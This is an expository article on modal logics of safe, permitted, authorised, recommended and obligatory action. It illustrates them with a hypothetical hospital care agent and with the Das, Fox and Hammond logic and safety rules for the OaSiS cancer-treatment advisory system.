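# Modal logics of recommended, safe, authorised and preferred action

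## The basic tools: possible worlds, time and obligation

Modal logics of action are formal languages for stating which of an agent's possible actions are safe, permitted, authorised, recommended or obligatory, and for working out what follows from those statements. They add operators for possibility, time, action and duty to propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". The part that deals with duty and permission is called deontic logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Georg Henrik von Wright made it a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951, after one significant earlier attempt by Ernst Mally in 1926. The philosopher Arthur Prior began to develop the logic of time in the 1950s.

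Computer scientists later applied both to software agents. In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish two uses. An agent may reason in the logic itself, which then has to be simple enough to compute with while the agent acts. Or a designer may use the logic to specify what the agent should do and to verify that it does so. The designer's language can be much richer, and the agent need not be capable of logical reasoning.

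### One action, five verdicts

Suppose a software agent monitors a hospital patient at night and controls a dispenser of painkillers. The patient reports pain. The agent can give the drug, wait, or call a doctor. Two ward rules apply. The agent must respond to pain by giving the drug or calling a doctor, and no patient is to come to harm. Nobody has ruled on whether software may give this drug. The treatment guideline lists the drug as the best first response, and the drug's only known danger is a rare allergic reaction.

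Giving the drug is then safe if we count only normal outcomes, but unsafe if we count every outcome. It is permitted, in the sense that no rule forbids it. It is not authorised, because neither a rule nor a competent person has expressly allowed it. The guideline recommends it, but it is not obligatory, because calling the doctor would also satisfy the ward's first rule.

Small changes to the story show how the remaining notions differ. If the ward bans software from giving drugs at night, the action becomes forbidden, though it is as safe as before and the guideline still recommends it. If a new guideline puts the call first, giving the drug is no longer recommended but is still permitted. A doctor who signs "give if needed" authorises the drug without requiring it, while one who signs "give by ten o'clock" makes it obligatory. If the patient turns out to have a kidney disease that makes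 the drug dangerous, giving it is still authorised but is unsafe.

### Possible worlds

The standard way to give such words a precise meaning uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and formulas are true or false at a world. A Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, has three parts: a non-empty set W of worlds, an accessibility relation R between worlds, and a valuation V, which fixes the worlds at which each basic proposition is true. The relation determines which worlds count when one evaluates a modal operator at a given world. With φ standing for any formula, the two basic operators have these truth conditions:

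- □φ ("necessarily φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.
- ◇φ ("possibly φ") is true at w if and only if φ is true at some world accessible from w.

Each operator is the dual of the other: ◇φ amounts to ¬□¬φ, where ¬ means "not".

The care agent's situation fits into a model of four worlds, each a way the night could go. Let g mean that the agent gives the drug, c that it calls the doctor, and h that the patient comes to harm.

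| World | What happens | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | The agent gives the drug and the pain eases | g |
| w2 | The agent gives the drug and the patient has an allergic reaction | g, h |
| w3 | The agent calls the doctor | c |
| w4 | The agent waits and the pain continues | none of the three |

All four worlds are open when the agent decides, so let each world be accessible from all four. Suppose the agent waits, which makes w4 the actual world.

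The first formula, □(g → ¬h), means that in every accessible world, if the agent gives the drug, no harm follows. Such a conditional is false only where its first part is true and its second part is false. It is true at w3 and w4, where the agent does not give the drug, and at w1, where the agent gives the drug and nobody is harmed. It is false at w2, where both g and h are true. This one failure makes □(g → ¬h) false at w4.

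The formula ◇(g ∧ ¬h) is true when, in some accessible world, the agent gives the drug and no harm follows. It is true at w4 because w1 is such a world. Giving the drug can therefore go well, but is not certain to. If we treat allergic reactions as too abnormal to count and remove w2 from the accessible worlds, the first formula becomes true as well. "Safe in all outcomes" and "safe in all normal outcomes" differ only in the accessibility relation.

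### Obligation and permission

Standard deontic logic keeps these truth conditions and changes the relation. A world is accessible from w if it is ideal, meaning that nothing in it violates the norms in force at w. The box for this relation is O, "it is obligatory that", and the diamond is P, "it is permitted that". So Oφ is true if φ holds in all ideal worlds, and Pφ is true if φ holds in at least one.

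In the care model, w2 breaks the rule against harm and w4 breaks the rule that the agent must respond, which leaves w1 and w3 as the ideal worlds. O(g ∨ c) is therefore true at w4, meaning that the agent must give the drug or call. Og is false there because g is false at w3, and Pg is true because g is true at w1. The agent neither gives the drug nor calls at w4, which violates the obligation. Because such violations are possible, deontic logic does not accept the principle Oφ → φ, that whatever is obligatory happens.

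The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the axioms of the system. Besides the truths of propositional logic there are two:

- O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ)
- Oφ → ¬O¬φ

The rules of inference are modus ponens and a rule that makes every theorem obligatory. Few logicians defend the second rule on its merits. It mainly keeps the system within a well-studied family of modal logics.

Since Pφ is the dual of Oφ, the second axiom is equivalent to Oφ → Pφ, which means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The axiom depends on seriality, the condition that every world has at least one world accessible from it. If Oφ is true at w, then by seriality some ideal world v is accessible from w, and φ is true at v. If O¬φ were also true at w, ¬φ would be true at v too, which is impossible. If no world were accessible from w, "φ holds in every ideal world" would be vacuously true for every φ, and "φ holds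 in some ideal world" would be false, so everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted. The axiom therefore amounts to the assumption that one can satisfy all the norms together.

Both relations can be combined in a single model by adding a constant N, which is true at exactly the worlds where all norms are satisfied. If □ ranges over all the worlds still open to the agent, Oφ becomes □(N → φ), which means that the agent cannot satisfy the norms without φ. The textbook *Logic 2* traces this idea to Leibniz. Alan Ross Anderson later used the opposite constant, which stands for a violation or a liability to sanction. In his version, φ is obligatory when its absence necessarily brings about that violation or liability.

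With N in hand, two kinds of permission are easy to separate.

- Weak permission is not being forbidden: ◇(φ ∧ N). Some way of doing the thing is acceptable.
- Strong permission requires that every way of doing it be acceptable: □(φ → N). A strong permission to do one thing or another therefore covers both, a property known as free choice.

Giving the drug is weakly permitted in the care model because the agent gives it at w1 without any norm being broken. It is not strongly permitted, since a norm is broken at w2, where the agent also gives the drug.

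Neither formula captures authorisation. In standard deontic logic every proposition is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so the logic cannot represent matters that the rules do not cover. Such gaps are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website that stores people's search data before any law has dealt with the practice, and the night-time painkiller is another. Weak permission treats whatever falls in a gap as permitted. To represent authorisation one needs a further operator or a separate set of permissive rules, and these can clash with the obligations. Žarnić therefore distinguishes two kinds of consistency. The norms should not require both φ and ¬φ, and they should not require φ while expressly permitting ¬φ. If a ward protocol requires the agent to give the drug and a doctor's note allows the agent to withhold it, the norms meet the first condition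 but not the second.

Recommendation does not fit the standard system either. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but if O stands for "ought" and P for "can", it becomes Oφ ∧ P¬φ, which is a contradiction in that system. It is better to read O as "must" and give recommendation its own operator.

Dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal does not help when something has already gone wrong. If the evening nurse forgot a dose, every world still open to the agent contains a violation, so none is ideal. *Logic 2* replaces the division with a preference ordering, which ranks worlds from better to worse. Oφ is then true if φ holds in all the best worlds still open. The same ranking gives a meaning to conditional obligation. O(ψ/φ), read "if φ, then it ought to be that ψ", is true if ψ holds in all the best open worlds where φ is true. For example, the norm "if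 the agent waits, it must record why" ranks the worlds in which the agent waits, without implying that waiting was acceptable.

### Time and deadlines

So far each world has been a whole night, and formulas could not refer to the moments within it. Temporal logic evaluates formulas at moments. These are its operators on a single line of discrete moments:

- Next: Xφ is true at a moment if φ is true at the following one.
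- Always: Gφ is true if φ is true now and at every later moment.
- Eventually: Fφ is true if φ is true now or at some later moment.
- Until: φ U ψ is true if ψ is true now or at some later moment, and φ is true at every moment from now up to that one.

Authors differ on whether the future includes the present. Singh, Rao and Georgeff include it, as these definitions do, while *Logic 2* counts only later moments. Under *Logic 2*, a drug given now would not make "eventually the agent gives the drug" true. The difference matters when someone checks a norm against a log.

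Suppose now that the doctor has signed "give by ten o'clock". Let d mean that it is ten o'clock. The norm is:

O(¬d U g)

The formula ¬d U g requires that the agent give the drug and that every earlier moment be before ten. Suppose a record has one entry every half hour, starting at nine. If the agent gives the drug at half past nine, the formula is true at nine, because the only earlier entry is at nine. It is also true if the agent gives the drug at ten. If the agent waits until half past ten, the formula is false, because ten o'clock passes before the dose. An observer can report the breach at ten, without waiting for the late dose.

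Without the deadline, the norm would be O(Fg), which means that the agent must eventually give the drug. No finite record could show a breach of that norm, because the next entry could always record that the agent gave the drug. The deadline formula does not specify whether an agent who misses the deadline must still give the drug after ten, so a second norm is needed for that.

Linear time has one course of events, like the record just described. In branching time, the past is settled but several futures lead on from the present, so a formula needs to specify which futures it is about. Singh, Rao and Georgeff write A for "on all paths from here" and E for "on some path from here". When the care agent decides, "the pain eases" is true at some point on the path through w1 but at no point on the path through w4, so EF(the pain eases) is true and AF(the pain eases) is false.

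Plain "will" is harder to define. If it means "in some future", then a coin that lands heads in one possible future and tails in another will land heads and will also land tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* describes two remedies that Prior worked out and associated with Peirce and Ockham. On the Peircean reading, "will" means "in every future". On the Ockhamist reading, a formula is true or false only at a moment together with a history, which is one complete course of events through that moment.

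### What ought to be and what ought to be done

"No patient is to come to harm" describes how things ought to be, while "The agent must give the drug or call" describes what someone ought to do. In the care model, h is a property, a proposition about how things are, whereas g and c are action propositions, which state that an action takes place. In the logic for cancer treatment, both kinds of proposition hold over intervals of time. The patient's condition is enough to show a breach of the first sort of norm, but showing a breach of the second requires a record of what the agent did.

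In computing, Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* attaches norms to actions. Earlier work in their field attached them to states, so that a vehicle was permitted to be in an intersection while the light was green and lost that permission when the light turned red.

Much of deontic logic has reduced the second kind of norm to the first, treating "the agent ought to do X" as "it ought to be that the agent does X". One difficulty is that an impersonal "ought" doesn't specify who bears the duty. If Amy has promised to play with Betty, and Betty has promised not to play with Amy, then "it ought to be that Amy plays with Betty" leaves out that the duty is Amy's.

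John Horty found a deeper problem. An agent with $5 can gamble it, ending up with either $10 or nothing, or refrain and keep the $5. If worlds with more money are better, the agent gambles and wins in all the best worlds, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. Yet nobody would advise the bet on this information. The ranking puts the winning world first even though the agent cannot choose to win. The care agent is in the same position if w1 ranks highest. Og becomes true, although the agent cannot choose w1 without risking w2.

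Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, proposed comparing actions, rather than worlds, by dominance, an idea from decision theory. One action dominates another if it does at least as well however everything else turns out, and better in some case. Gambling does better than refraining if the bet would win ($10 against $5) and worse otherwise (nothing against $5), so neither dominates and neither is what the agent ought to do. Horty developed the theory further in the book *Agency and deontic logic* (2001). Critics have replied that the gambling case is a problem only for the best-worlds reading of O, or that similar puzzles arise where no agent is involved. Even if either reply is right, one cannot use a best-worlds O to derive advice for an agent directly from the ranking of outcomes.

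### Three ways to represent an action

The simplest approach is to treat an action as a proposition. "The agent gives the drug" is then true or false at a world or a time, so every operator above applies to it directly, as in ¬d U g.

The second way treats an action as a term, an expression that names an action and has no truth value. In dynamic logic each action has an accessibility relation that links the worlds where one can perform it to the worlds where it may end. If a names giving the drug, [a]¬h means that no harm is present however the action ends, and ⟨a⟩¬h means that the action can end with no harm present. Terms combine into programs, such as a; b for a followed by b, and a + b for a choice between them. Terms can also specify the manner of an action. Claßen and Delgrande write close(door; {gently}) for closing a door gently, so that a norm can govern how the agent acts as well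 as what it does.

Negating an action term is harder than negating a sentence. It is clear when "the agent gives the drug" is false, but less clear which action "not giving the drug" names. Claßen and Delgrande point out that if "not eating a pizza" covered every change of situation other than the one that eating it produces, travelling back in time would be a way of not eating it. They adopt a narrow definition, in which refraining from a single action means performing some other single action.

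The third way represents an action as an agent's choice among possible futures. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed this approach, called STIT (for "seeing to it that"), from Prior's branching time. At each moment, the agent's options divide the histories running through that moment into groups. The agent can choose a group, but which history in that group comes about depends on chance and other agents. An agent sees to it that φ if φ holds in every history of the chosen group. Some versions also require that φ was not already inevitable.

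The care agent has three groups to choose from: {w1, w2} by giving the drug, {w3} by calling and {w4} by waiting. At w1 no harm occurs, but the agent does not see to it that no harm occurs, because the same choice could have led to w2. At w2 harm occurs, and by the same reasoning the agent does not see to the harm. Three norms that are easy to confuse in English now have different formulas:

- O stit ¬h: the agent ought to see to it that no harm occurs.
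- O ¬stit h: the agent ought not to see to it that harm occurs.
- ¬O stit h: the agent has no duty to see to it that harm occurs.

An agent that gives the drug breaches the first norm even if the patient recovers, and complies with the second even if the patient has the reaction. The third norm imposes no duty.

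## Cancer treatment: a logic of time, safe action and obligation

In the early 1990s Subrata Das, John Fox and Peter Hammond developed logics for software that would advise doctors on cancer treatment. Fox and Hammond worked at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, and Das at Queen Mary and Westfield College, also in London. Fox had started out as a researcher with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. He told Muehlhauser in *John Fox on AI safety* that after returning to Britain in 1975 he began to combine his interest in theories of reasoning with the design of medical systems.

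The group's prototype, OaSiS, suggested treatment for a patient, and the doctor could accept or change the suggestion. A bad suggestion or a bad change could kill the patient, so the group needed a language for stating which actions were safe, allowed or required, and when.

### Toxic drugs and long protocols

Oncologists do not know the best treatment for many cancers, so they enter patients in clinical trials that compare combinations of surgery, radiotherapy, hormone therapy and chemotherapy. Each trial follows a protocol, a detailed written plan. In *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994) reported that a clinic might use as many as 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. More doctors were also becoming involved in chemotherapy, which made inconsistent treatment more likely.

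The dose of chemotherapy that works best against a tumour is usually close to one that threatens the patient's life. The drugs suppress the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and damage the lining of the gut. A patient with few white cells may die of an infection, and one with few platelets may bleed to death. The route also matters, and patients have died after a wrong dose of methotrexate or another drug was injected into the fluid around the spinal cord.

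OaSiS drew on ONCOCIN and related programs, which researchers at Stanford University had been developing for fourteen years. It was a shell into which a clinic could load any protocol that could be represented in the required form. Hammond (1994) writes in *OaSiS* that the system had a highly graphical interface and was meant to improve both the collection of trial data and the safety of treatment.

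The work was part of RED, a project the British government funded under a programme on safety-critical systems. Lloyd's Register of Shipping took part because it wanted to know how to assess such software, and the law firm Masons because it wanted to know who would be liable for it. Fox and Thomson later asked in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* who would be responsible for a system's bad advice, and they knew of no case law that settled the question.

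### Four general safety rules

Before implementing OaSiS, Hammond and colleagues studied many written protocols and discussed them with clinical and pharmacy staff. Many of the individual warnings shared patterns of reasoning. The group wrote these patterns as general rules, with variables for the actions, the effect and the plan, and set out four in detail.

| Rule | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
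| P | Action 2 is a necessary part of the plan and has a potentially hazardous effect. Action 1 helps avoid the effect and is compatible with the plan. | Perform action 1 to counteract action 2 |
| W | The action is a necessary part of the plan, and performing it incorrectly has a potentially hazardous effect. | Warn of the effect |
| AE | Action 2 is a necessary part of the plan and has a potentially hazardous effect. Action 1 makes the effect worse or more likely, and has an alternative without it. | Do not perform action 1 during action 2 |
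| RE | Action 2 is a necessary part of the plan, and action 1 makes it less effective. Action 1 is unnecessary or has an alternative. | Do not perform action 1 during action 2 |

Rule P covers giving patients extra fluids before chemotherapy that will make them vomit, and antibiotics when the treatment suppresses their bone marrow. Rule W covers the warning to infuse the drug piroxantrone slowly because of the risk of major seizures. Under AE, doctors should avoid gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, while giving cisplatin, a cancer drug that can also do so. Under RE, they should not give aspirin with one form of interferon, because aspirin makes the interferon less effective and indomethacin does not.

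The rules mention no drugs, so they yield advice only when combined with pharmacological facts. Hammond and colleagues thought trial-design software could use P and a store of such facts to write safety clauses for new protocols, though they worried that highly trained clinicians might find the clauses patronising. They also suggested that the rules might apply outside medicine.

AE forbids only avoidable risks. Suppose that every antibiotic effective against a patient's infection also damages the kidneys. The last condition of AE then fails, so the rule forbids none of them. This is reasonable, because the infection may be the greater danger, but an action that AE does not forbid can still be hazardous.

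The rules also require a detailed description of the action. Medroxyprogesterone suspension must be shaken well before a nurse gives it, whereas GM-CSF must not be shaken. Doctors give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe loss of white cells. The description therefore has to include the route, the rate, the preparation and sometimes the order, as well as the drug, much as Claßen and Delgrande's terms specify how an agent closes a door.

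Some instructions did not fit the pattern. One protocol ruled out blood counts as a reason to change the dose of a growth factor, a drug that stimulates the production of white cells. Another instruction ruled out raised bilirubin, which doctors measure to assess the liver, as a reason to reduce etoposide. Such instructions forbid acting for a particular reason but leave the doctor free to change the dose for another. Hammond and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how best to handle them.

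### Vetting a doctor's changes

The group first represented the rules as extended Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a rule with a single conclusion and a list of conditions, as in "p if q and r". Programs in the logic programming language Prolog consist of such clauses. Hammond presented OaSiS at a conference on practical applications of Prolog in April 1994.

AE and RE served as integrity constraints, which are conditions that a database must satisfy after every change. The database here held the treatment decisions that the doctor and the program had negotiated. When the doctor altered a suggestion, the program checked the altered plan against the constraints, and an unsuitable change was to give way to a safer alternative. In simplified notation, AE becomes:

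¬(during(a, b) ∧ necessary(b) ∧ produces(b, e) ∧ hazardous(e) ∧ aggravates(a, e) ∧ alternative(c, a, e))

The last condition means that c can replace a and does not have the effect e. The constraint holds if no choice of a, b, c and e makes all six conditions true.

Deontic logic allows for worlds in which an agent violates an obligation, so one can ask what the agent should do next. An integrity constraint, by contrast, keeps a record of the violation out of the database. If a doctor gives gentamicin during cisplatin treatment, the patient's kidneys are at risk whether or not the database accepts the entry, and the constraint does not specify what to do about it.

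Hammond and colleagues called the Horn clauses a reasonable starting point but named two gaps. The clauses did not represent the order in time of actions, adverse events and the measures taken against those events. They also did not represent obligation, permission or authorisation, which came up frequently in protocols. The group experimented with a modal logic to fill these gaps, building on a 1993 paper by Das and Fox on reasoning about safety and another by Das and Hammond about time.

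### Properties and events

Treatment takes time, so a logic of treatment needs to describe what is true over a stretch of time as well as at a moment. The computer scientist James Allen published an influential theory of this kind in 1983 and 1984. Its basic units are intervals, and any two intervals stand in exactly one of thirteen relations. For example, one may come before the other, end just as the other starts, overlap it, or lie inside it.

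Allen distinguished properties from events by how they relate to the parts of an interval:

- A property holds over an interval if and only if it holds over every part of it.
- If an event occurs over an interval, it does not occur over any smaller part of it.

A low white-cell count is a property, so if it holds from Monday to Friday, it also holds on Wednesday. A five-day course of cisplatin is an event, and if the patient receives it from Monday to Friday, only a fifth of it occurs on Wednesday. A program that treated the course as a property would infer that the patient had received a full course on each of the five days.

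Allen's third category, processes, covers things such as a drug running into a vein. If a process goes on over an interval, it also goes on over some smaller part of that interval, but it may stop and start. A twelve-hour infusion that the nurse interrupts for ten minutes is still one process.

Negation needs care once formulas refer to intervals. Suppose the count is low on Monday and normal by Thursday. "The count is low from Monday to Friday" is false, because the property fails on part of the interval. "The count is not low from Monday to Friday" can mean just that, in which case it is true. It can also mean that the count is low at no time in the week, which is false. With [t1, t2] standing for "during the interval from t1 to t2", the two readings are:

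- ¬[Mon, Fri]low: the count is not low throughout the week.
- [Mon, Fri]¬low: the count is low at no time in the week.

A rule that permits a dose when the first formula is true would permit it for a patient whose marrow had been failing on Monday, but the same rule with the second formula would not.

### The interval logic of Das and Hammond

Das and Hammond published their interval-based modal temporal logic in 1993. It distinguishes properties from actions, which replace Allen's events, and its operator includes the interval's start and end times. In the version that Hammond and colleagues described, [t1, t2]f means that action f is taken, or property f is true, during the interval from t1 to t2. The operators G and F instead refer to the future relative to a present moment, without specifying dates. Dated intervals suit a protocol because it assigns drugs to numbered days of a treatment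 cycle.

For a property, "during" naturally means throughout. For an action, it can mean either that the action fills the interval exactly, as Allen's events do, or that it takes place at some point inside. If a single injection is recorded on day 3, the formula [1, 5]give, which covers days 1 to 5, is true only on the second reading. That reading also lets the formula express a dose that is due by day 5. Hammond and colleagues' short definition fits both readings.

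The group wanted to compute with the logic in ordinary first-order logic, the logic of predicates and quantifiers on which Prolog rests. Their procedure removes a modal operator and moves its information into the terms of the formula. A simple illustration shows the idea:

- [21, 22]low(count) becomes holds(low(count), 21, 22).
- [SAFE]give(antibiotic) becomes safe(give(antibiotic)).

On the right, "low(count)" now names a property and "give(antibiotic)" an action, and neither is a statement by itself. Applying the predicates "holds" and "safe" to them produces statements. In the previous section's terminology, the translation turns action propositions into action terms.

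A drawback of this translation is that nothing follows from safe(give(antibiotic)) unless some axiom or rule mentions the predicate "safe". The operator is then just a label, and its meaning has to come from the medical rules.

### The added operators

The safety logic adds five operators to the one for time.

| Formula | Meaning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| [RECO]a | a can be recommended | actions |
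| [SAFE]a | a is safe | actions |
| [AUTH]a | a is authorised | actions |
| [PREF](a, b) | a is preferred to b | pairs of actions |
| [OBLG]f | f is obligatory | actions or properties |
| [t1, t2]f | f is taken, or is true, from t1 to t2 | actions or properties |

Obligation is the only one of the five that applies to properties as well as actions. A protocol can require a property, such as the patient being well hydrated before a dose, or an action, such as the nurse starting a drip. Meeting one duty does not guarantee meeting the other, because a patient may drink enough without a drip, and a drip may fail to hydrate the patient.

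Safety, in contrast, applies only to actions. The group's general rules classify effects as potentially hazardous, but "hazardous" is an ordinary predicate there, not a modal operator. A workable definition of a safe action has to take account of the rest of the plan, since a dose that is too dangerous alone may be acceptable with fluids and antibiotics. Defining a safe action as one without hazardous effects would be useless in oncology, because it would exclude nearly every dose of chemotherapy. Anderson's logic of prudence and the safety logics of John Bell and Zhisheng Huang define "safe" in other ways.

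[RECO]a means only that a *can* be recommended, so it may hold for several competing treatments at once. The program needs [PREF] to choose among them. [PREF] suits one finding from the group's review, that oncologists believed ifosfamide worked better over five days than as a single dose. Das returned to preference in a separate 1995 paper, *A logical reasoning with preference*.

Permission has no operator of its own, although Hammond and colleagues mentioned it among the notions that protocols contain. In standard deontic logic, one could define it as the absence of a duty to refrain, ¬[OBLG]¬a, but this formula places a negation inside the operator, and the forms in the table attach operators only to a simple action or property. For the same reason, the forms cannot directly state that an action is forbidden, which the conclusions of AE and RE seem to require.

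The operators also omit the people involved. [AUTH]a does not specify who has the authorisation or who gave it, so it cannot show whether the giver had the institutional power to do so. [OBLG]a does not specify whether the duty falls on the doctor, the nurse or the pharmacist. These omissions may do little harm in a program that advises one doctor about one patient, but they would matter to an inquiry into a missed dose.

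Combining obligation with time raises a further question about the order of the operators. Suppose a dose is due between day 8 and day 10.

- [OBLG][8, 10]give: it is obligatory that the dose be given between day 8 and day 10.
- [8, 10][OBLG]give: between day 8 and day 10, it is obligatory to give the dose.

In the first formula, the times apply to the dose, as a deadline requires. In the second, they apply to the duty, which lapses after day 10, and nothing specifies when the dose must be given. As it stands, the table allows neither formula, because each of its operators applies directly to an action or property. Das and Hammond devoted a document to combining the operators, *A Logic of Action, Obligation and Time*, which their college's computer science department issued in 1994.

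### Actions as steps between worlds

Hammond and colleagues chose a possible-worlds semantics because a patient's condition changes often, and they thought classical logic had no proper account of updates. In their semantics, an action changes one world into another. The accessibility relation links the present world to the permissible worlds, each of which the doctor can reach by performing an action.

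This semantics resembles that of dynamic logic, in which actions are steps from world to world. The logic's formulas, however, represent actions as propositions, so [t1, t2]f treats an action as something true or false over an interval.

If the relation leads only to permissible worlds, the logic resembles standard deontic logic, where the accessible worlds are the ideal ones. But a doctor can do something impermissible, and the program then has to reason about a patient in a world the relation does not reach. A second relation, covering everything that could happen, would solve this problem.

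A single relation cannot distinguish all the operators either. If "safe" and "authorised" both meant "leads to a permissible world", they would be true of the same actions. Each operator needs its own truth condition, which the group's brief sketch of the semantics does not provide.

According to Hammond and colleagues, sentences about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation all translate into first-order logic, while those about obligation and preference in general do not. Possible worlds alone cannot explain this, because first-order logic can express the truth condition of an ordinary box by quantifying over worlds: "for every world v accessible from w, φ is true at v". The obstacle must be some special feature of the obligation and preference operators, or a requirement that the translation do without worlds. In practice, Prolog could be used to infer which treatments were safe,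 but other methods were needed to infer which were obligatory.

### Links between the operators

Hammond and colleagues stated no axioms connecting the operators of their logic, such as one that makes every obligatory action authorised, although one would expect a logic of this kind to have them. Clinical cases are still a good test of candidate axioms, and count against most of them.

The principle **[SAFE]a → [AUTH]a** (whatever is safe is authorised) is unsuitable here because a trial compares fixed treatments, so the protocol may not allow an extra drug even if it is harmless. The principle would also make authorisation pointless, since authorisation is meant to require more than the absence of danger.

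The principle **[AUTH]a → [SAFE]a** (whatever is authorised is safe) can fail here. As with the care agent's painkiller, a dose can become dangerous after a doctor has authorised it, for example because the patient's white-cell count collapses.

The principle [PREF](a, b) → [RECO]a (whatever is preferred to something can be recommended) fails when both actions are bad. Ifosfamide over five days may be better than a single dose, but a patient who cannot tolerate ifosfamide should have neither.

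**[RECO]a → [SAFE]a** means that whatever can be recommended is safe. This principle fails if a safe action must have no hazardous effects, because doctors rightly recommend chemotherapy despite its hazards. It is attractive if an action is safe when the plan keeps its hazards within acceptable limits, and the designer of an advisory system would then have good reason to insist on it.

Under the axiom **[OBLG]a → [AUTH]a**, every obligatory action is authorised. Without it, a nurse could be obliged to give an antidote at once without being authorised to do so. Such conflicts occur in hospitals. A designer who adopts the axiom treats them as errors in the rules, while one who rejects it can represent them and search a protocol for them.

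The choice in the last case depends on whether the logic is for software that gives advice, which needs consistent rules, or for software that audits protocols, which must be able to describe inconsistent rules.

### A worked example: the low white-cell count

The patient, dates and dosing rule in the following example are invented, but rules P and AE and the facts about the drugs come from Hammond and colleagues.

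A patient is receiving chemotherapy in three-week cycles, each of which begins with five days of cisplatin. The next cycle is due on day 22. A blood test on day 21 shows a low white-cell count:

[21, 21]low

The doctor wants to start the cycle on time. Rule P applies, with antibiotics as action 1 and chemotherapy as action 2. Chemotherapy is a necessary part of the plan, but it exposes the patient to infection by suppressing the marrow. Antibiotics help to avoid infection and are compatible with the plan, so the doctor should give them.

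To write this conclusion in the modal logic, one has to decide whether "should" expresses a recommendation or an obligation. A doctor may decline the advice [RECO]antibiotics without breaking a rule, but a doctor who gives no antibiotics under [OBLG]antibiotics breaches the protocol. The informal rule fits both formulas, and the program ought to respond differently to a refusal in each case.

The doctor accepts the point and enters gentamicin for the same five days as the cisplatin:

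[22, 26]cisplatin ∧ [22, 26]gentamicin

The program now checks AE, with gentamicin as action 1.

| Condition | In this case |
|---|---|
| Action 2 is a necessary part of the plan | Cisplatin is |
| Action 2 has a potentially hazardous effect | Cisplatin can damage the kidneys |
| Action 1 makes the effect worse or more likely | Gentamicin can also damage the kidneys |
| Action 1 has an alternative without the effect | Another suitable antibiotic spares the kidneys |
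| Action 1 takes place during action 2 | Both run from day 22 to day 26 |

All the conditions hold, so the new plan violates the constraint. The doctor replaces gentamicin with the other antibiotic and the plan passes.

Nobody has yet asked whether the patient should receive the next cycle at all. P and AE cannot settle that. Both take the chemotherapy as a necessary part of the plan and concern what should accompany it. They have no condition about the patient's present blood count, and P would have recommended antibiotics on day 21 even if the count had been normal. The decision about the dose requires a rule that mentions the patient's state, such as this invented one:

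[21, 21]low → [PREF](postpone, start)

If the count is low on the day before a cycle is due, postponing the cycle is preferable to starting it, but the rule does not forbid the doctor to start. A stricter protocol would withdraw the doctor's authorisation instead, with ¬[AUTH]start as the conclusion.

Suppose the doctor postpones the cycle by a week, so that cisplatin runs from day 29 to day 33. If the doctor still wants gentamicin from day 22 to day 26, the two intervals no longer overlap, and AE does not rule out the plan. A program that recorded which drugs were in the plan but not when the patient would receive them would have to produce the same result in both cases.

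The general rule, AE, is also narrower than the medical advice. AE covers action 1 only *during* action 2, while the advice is to avoid drugs like gentamicin during cisplatin and immediately afterwards. If the patient had finished cisplatin on day 21, AE, read strictly, would allow gentamicin on day 22. To close this gap, a designer could extend the interval by the number of days the kidneys remain vulnerable.

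### The domino model

Choosing between "start" and "postpone" is one step in a longer process. Das and Fox called their model of this process the domino model, after the shape of its diagram. An agent begins with beliefs about its situation. A belief may give rise to a goal, such as protecting the patient from infection because the count is low. The agent then proposes options for reaching the goal and assembles arguments for and against each. It weighs the arguments and commits to a new belief, such as a diagnosis, or to a plan. It carries out the plan as a series of actions, whose results change its beliefs, and the cycle starts again.

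In *A canonical theory of dynamic decision-making*, Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013) defended a later theory with much the same cycle. They objected that most theories of decision start from a fixed set of options, whereas a doctor first has to notice that a decision is needed and work out what the options are. Theories that maximise expected value also need probabilities and utilities that are often hard to estimate. Arguments require less information, since a doctor may know that a low count is a reason to postpone treatment without being able to put a number on the risk.

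Under the model, a designer can handle safety in two ways. A hazard can count as an argument against an option, to be weighed with the others, or it can remove the option before any weighing begins. In OaSiS, AE and RE applied the second method to changes that a doctor proposed. A veto is easier to check, and no number of minor advantages can outweigh it. But it can also block the least bad choice in an emergency, which may be why both rules include the condition about alternatives.

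Arguments also give a way to represent the instructions that the group could not classify. The instruction "Do not change the dose because of blood counts" removes an argument but no options. The safety logic has no operators that apply to reasons, so it has no natural translation for this instruction. In the domino model, a designer could write it as a rule about which arguments the agent may use.

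### The evidence

The safety analysis for OaSiS is the main empirical support for the general rules. Besides the short paper with the four rules, the same four researchers published a longer account, *Safety and Decision Support in Oncology* (1994). They had studied the field in detail with oncologists, pharmacists and specialists in medical computing, and they argued for combining informal and formal analysis. The work shows that a few patterns can express a varied set of real warnings. Many of the examples come from a standard handbook of chemotherapy, so the group did not have to invent hazards to fit the rules.

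It does not show how many hazards the rules miss. To find out, someone would have to take protocols that the group had not used to write the rules and count the warnings that fit none of the patterns. Hammond and colleagues described the rules before a planned preliminary trial of OaSiS in an oncology clinic, and they reported no figures on how often the constraints caught a dangerous change, how often they blocked a sensible one, or whether patients came to less harm.

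The strongest formal result is a proof that the decision model's logic is sound and complete. By 1996 the group had expressed beliefs, goals, options, arguments and commitments in propositional modal logic, given the logic a possible-worlds semantics and proved both properties. Soundness means that every formula derivable from the axioms is true in all the models, and completeness means that every formula true in all the models is derivable from the axioms.

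The proof does not show whether the medical rules are right. If a programmer entered the instruction to shake GM-CSF, a sound logic would validly derive the wrong advice from it. A proof about beliefs, goals and commitments also does not extend to [SAFE], [AUTH] and [OBLG], which need their own axioms and truth conditions.

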